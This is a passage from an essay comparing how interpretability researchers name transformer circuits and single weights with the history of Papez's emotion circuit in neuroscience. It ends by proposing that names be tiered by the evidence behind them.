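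Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the bracket circuit's parts had about 1,500 connections in total, which the researchers thought would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

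The circuits may also be less faithful to the model than these checks suggest. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But Drori also invented a task that the model had no reason to have learned, producing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts.

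In another test, Drori searched for circuits using sentences that each named a man and a woman, then tested those circuits on sentences with two people of the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of these, but many of the circuits were wrong nearly every time. A circuit that always chose the opposite gender to the second name would fail in the same way. Some parts also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed.

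These failures show that a small, readable circuit can score well on a task without matching how the model performs it. They don't refute the OpenAI results, because Drori usually set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits.

### Labels for single connections

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested labels for single weights. They removed a weight, found the text where its removal changed the model's predictions most, and asked another language model to describe what those places had in common. For one weight, the description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

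To test a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied. They then calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_label − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

where each L is the model's loss. If the loss is normally 2.000, rises to 2.010 without the weight, and is 2.001 when the weight works only where the label applies, recovery is 0.9. They also did the reverse and kept the weight only where the label did not apply. If that gives a loss of 2.008, recovery there is only 0.2. The label's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and the pass mark was 0.75. A label also failed if it applied to more than half of the text, since a description that covers everything explains nothing.

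| Model | Weights whose label passed on the original text | Weights whose label reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but even in the sparse models, most labels that looked good at first failed the stricter test. In Pythia-70m, only about one in 30 passed. The percentages are probably too low, because labels were limited to simple patterns in nearby tokens. Even a label that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

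The method also showed that a reasonable name for a neuron can obscure the fact that it has several functions. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, so researchers would probably call it a digit detector. But its nine input weights had different labels, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Where the comparison with Papez fails

Papez knew roughly where some fibres ran, but not how strong the connections were or whether they excited or inhibited their targets. The fly's grooming neurons show why this matters, since a substantial direct connection had little effect once inhibition was active. A researcher studying a transformer can read the exact size and sign of every weight.

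A transformer's weights, architecture and input together also determine its scores for the next token. A transformer has nothing like the worm's drifting neuropeptides. Researchers who misread a transformer circuit have misunderstood information they already have, whereas Papez lacked much of the information he needed.

Experiments on a network are also far easier to repeat. Vann could cut each rat's mammillothalamic tract only once, and the rat's brain could adapt afterwards. A researcher can remove an attention head from a model, put it back and remove another, using the same input sentence each time.

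The word "circuit" also means different things in the two fields. Papez described a loop around which signals could travel. In a standard transformer, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones while the model chooses a token, so they cannot return to where they started until that token becomes part of the input. The evidence against Papez's serial loop is therefore not direct evidence about whether a circuit in a transformer is real.

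So we should not treat Papez's error as evidence that names based on weights are usually wrong. Some of these names have already passed tests that his never did.

### Where it holds

Any readable diagram leaves out most of the connections. Papez's loop omitted the direct fibres between the hippocampus and the anterior thalamic nuclei, and diagrams of GPT-2 small show only the strongest links between heads. A connection's size is not a safe guide to whether it belongs in the diagram, because interference weights can be large too. Once a diagram becomes familiar, people can easily forget that someone chose what to include.

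Papez applied the word "emotion" to every structure in his circuit. "Donkey Kong transistor" likewise names a part after a whole activity that needs it. A more complete wiring diagram would not prevent such naming, because Jonas and Kording's diagram was already complete.

### Three kinds of name

Researchers could reduce the risk by matching each name to the evidence for it. The most modest name is a structural description of what a part connects to or how it changes its input, such as "writes capitals when it reads countries". Anatomy or weights can support such a name without a removal test.

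A description of a tested role includes what depends on the part, in which system and on which tasks. An example is "Pythia 12B needs these 75 heads, as a group, to complete prompts about capitals." The description should also give the size of the effect, the removal method and the control tasks, because changing the method or the control tasks can change the result.

Names like "geography head" or "mechanism of emotion" imply a general function, which is what the part is for across many situations. Claiming such a function requires evidence from varied tasks, including some that could distinguish it from rival explanations, and the claim should predict what happens in new cases.

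The table applies this scheme to the mammillary bodies and to head 82 in OpenAI's sparse model.

| Kind of name | Mammillary bodies | Head 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural description | Receive fibres from the hippocampus and midbrain, and send fibres to the anterior thalamic nuclei | Finds an opening quotation mark and copies which kind it is |
| Tested role | Rats need their output to the thalamus to alternate between maze arms when scent cannot help | Belongs to a circuit that the model needs to close Python strings with the right mark |
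| General function | "Memory structure": partly supported | "String-closing head": not yet supported |

We learn more from the structural description of the attention head than from that of the mammillary bodies, because the weights specify what the head copies, while a tracing study shows only that fibres run from one place to another.

There is more evidence that the mammillary bodies have a general function, because damage to them or their output impairs memory in both rats and people. But "memory structure" is still too broad a name, because rats with a cut mammillothalamic tract can tell new objects from familiar ones. "Relay for hippocampal memories" would be a worse name, given Vann's results.

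For head 82, the removal test covered the whole circuit, which uses only a few of the head's channels. The head's other channels may do something unrelated to quotation marks. Gao and colleagues also checked the circuit's parts on the full range of training text and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning. The name "string-closing head" would be reasonable shorthand for the head's tested role if readers know which task it refers to.

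### The case for naming early

Researchers should be free to name circuits by their wiring before anyone has run a removal test. In the fly experiments, a researcher picking neuron types at random would have had to test about seven or eight to find one that caused feeding movements, but nearly every type the simulation picked out caused them. The simulation also predicted that six neuron types would be necessary for flies to respond to water, and experiments confirmed five of them. Even an imperfect prediction is useful if it takes little effort to make and helps researchers choose their next experiment.

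Sometimes a removal test isn't possible. Surgeons cannot make experimental cuts in healthy people, and testing every connection in a large language model would take too much computing power. A structural description still lets researchers record what they know without guessing at a function.

Researchers who guess a circuit's function from its wiring can mark the name as provisional and say what result would make them drop it. Papez could have called his loop "a candidate pathway for emotional experience" and said he would abandon the idea if people with a cut mammillothalamic tract still had normal feelings. His hypothesis would have been just as bold, and later readers would have known which experiment still needed to be done.
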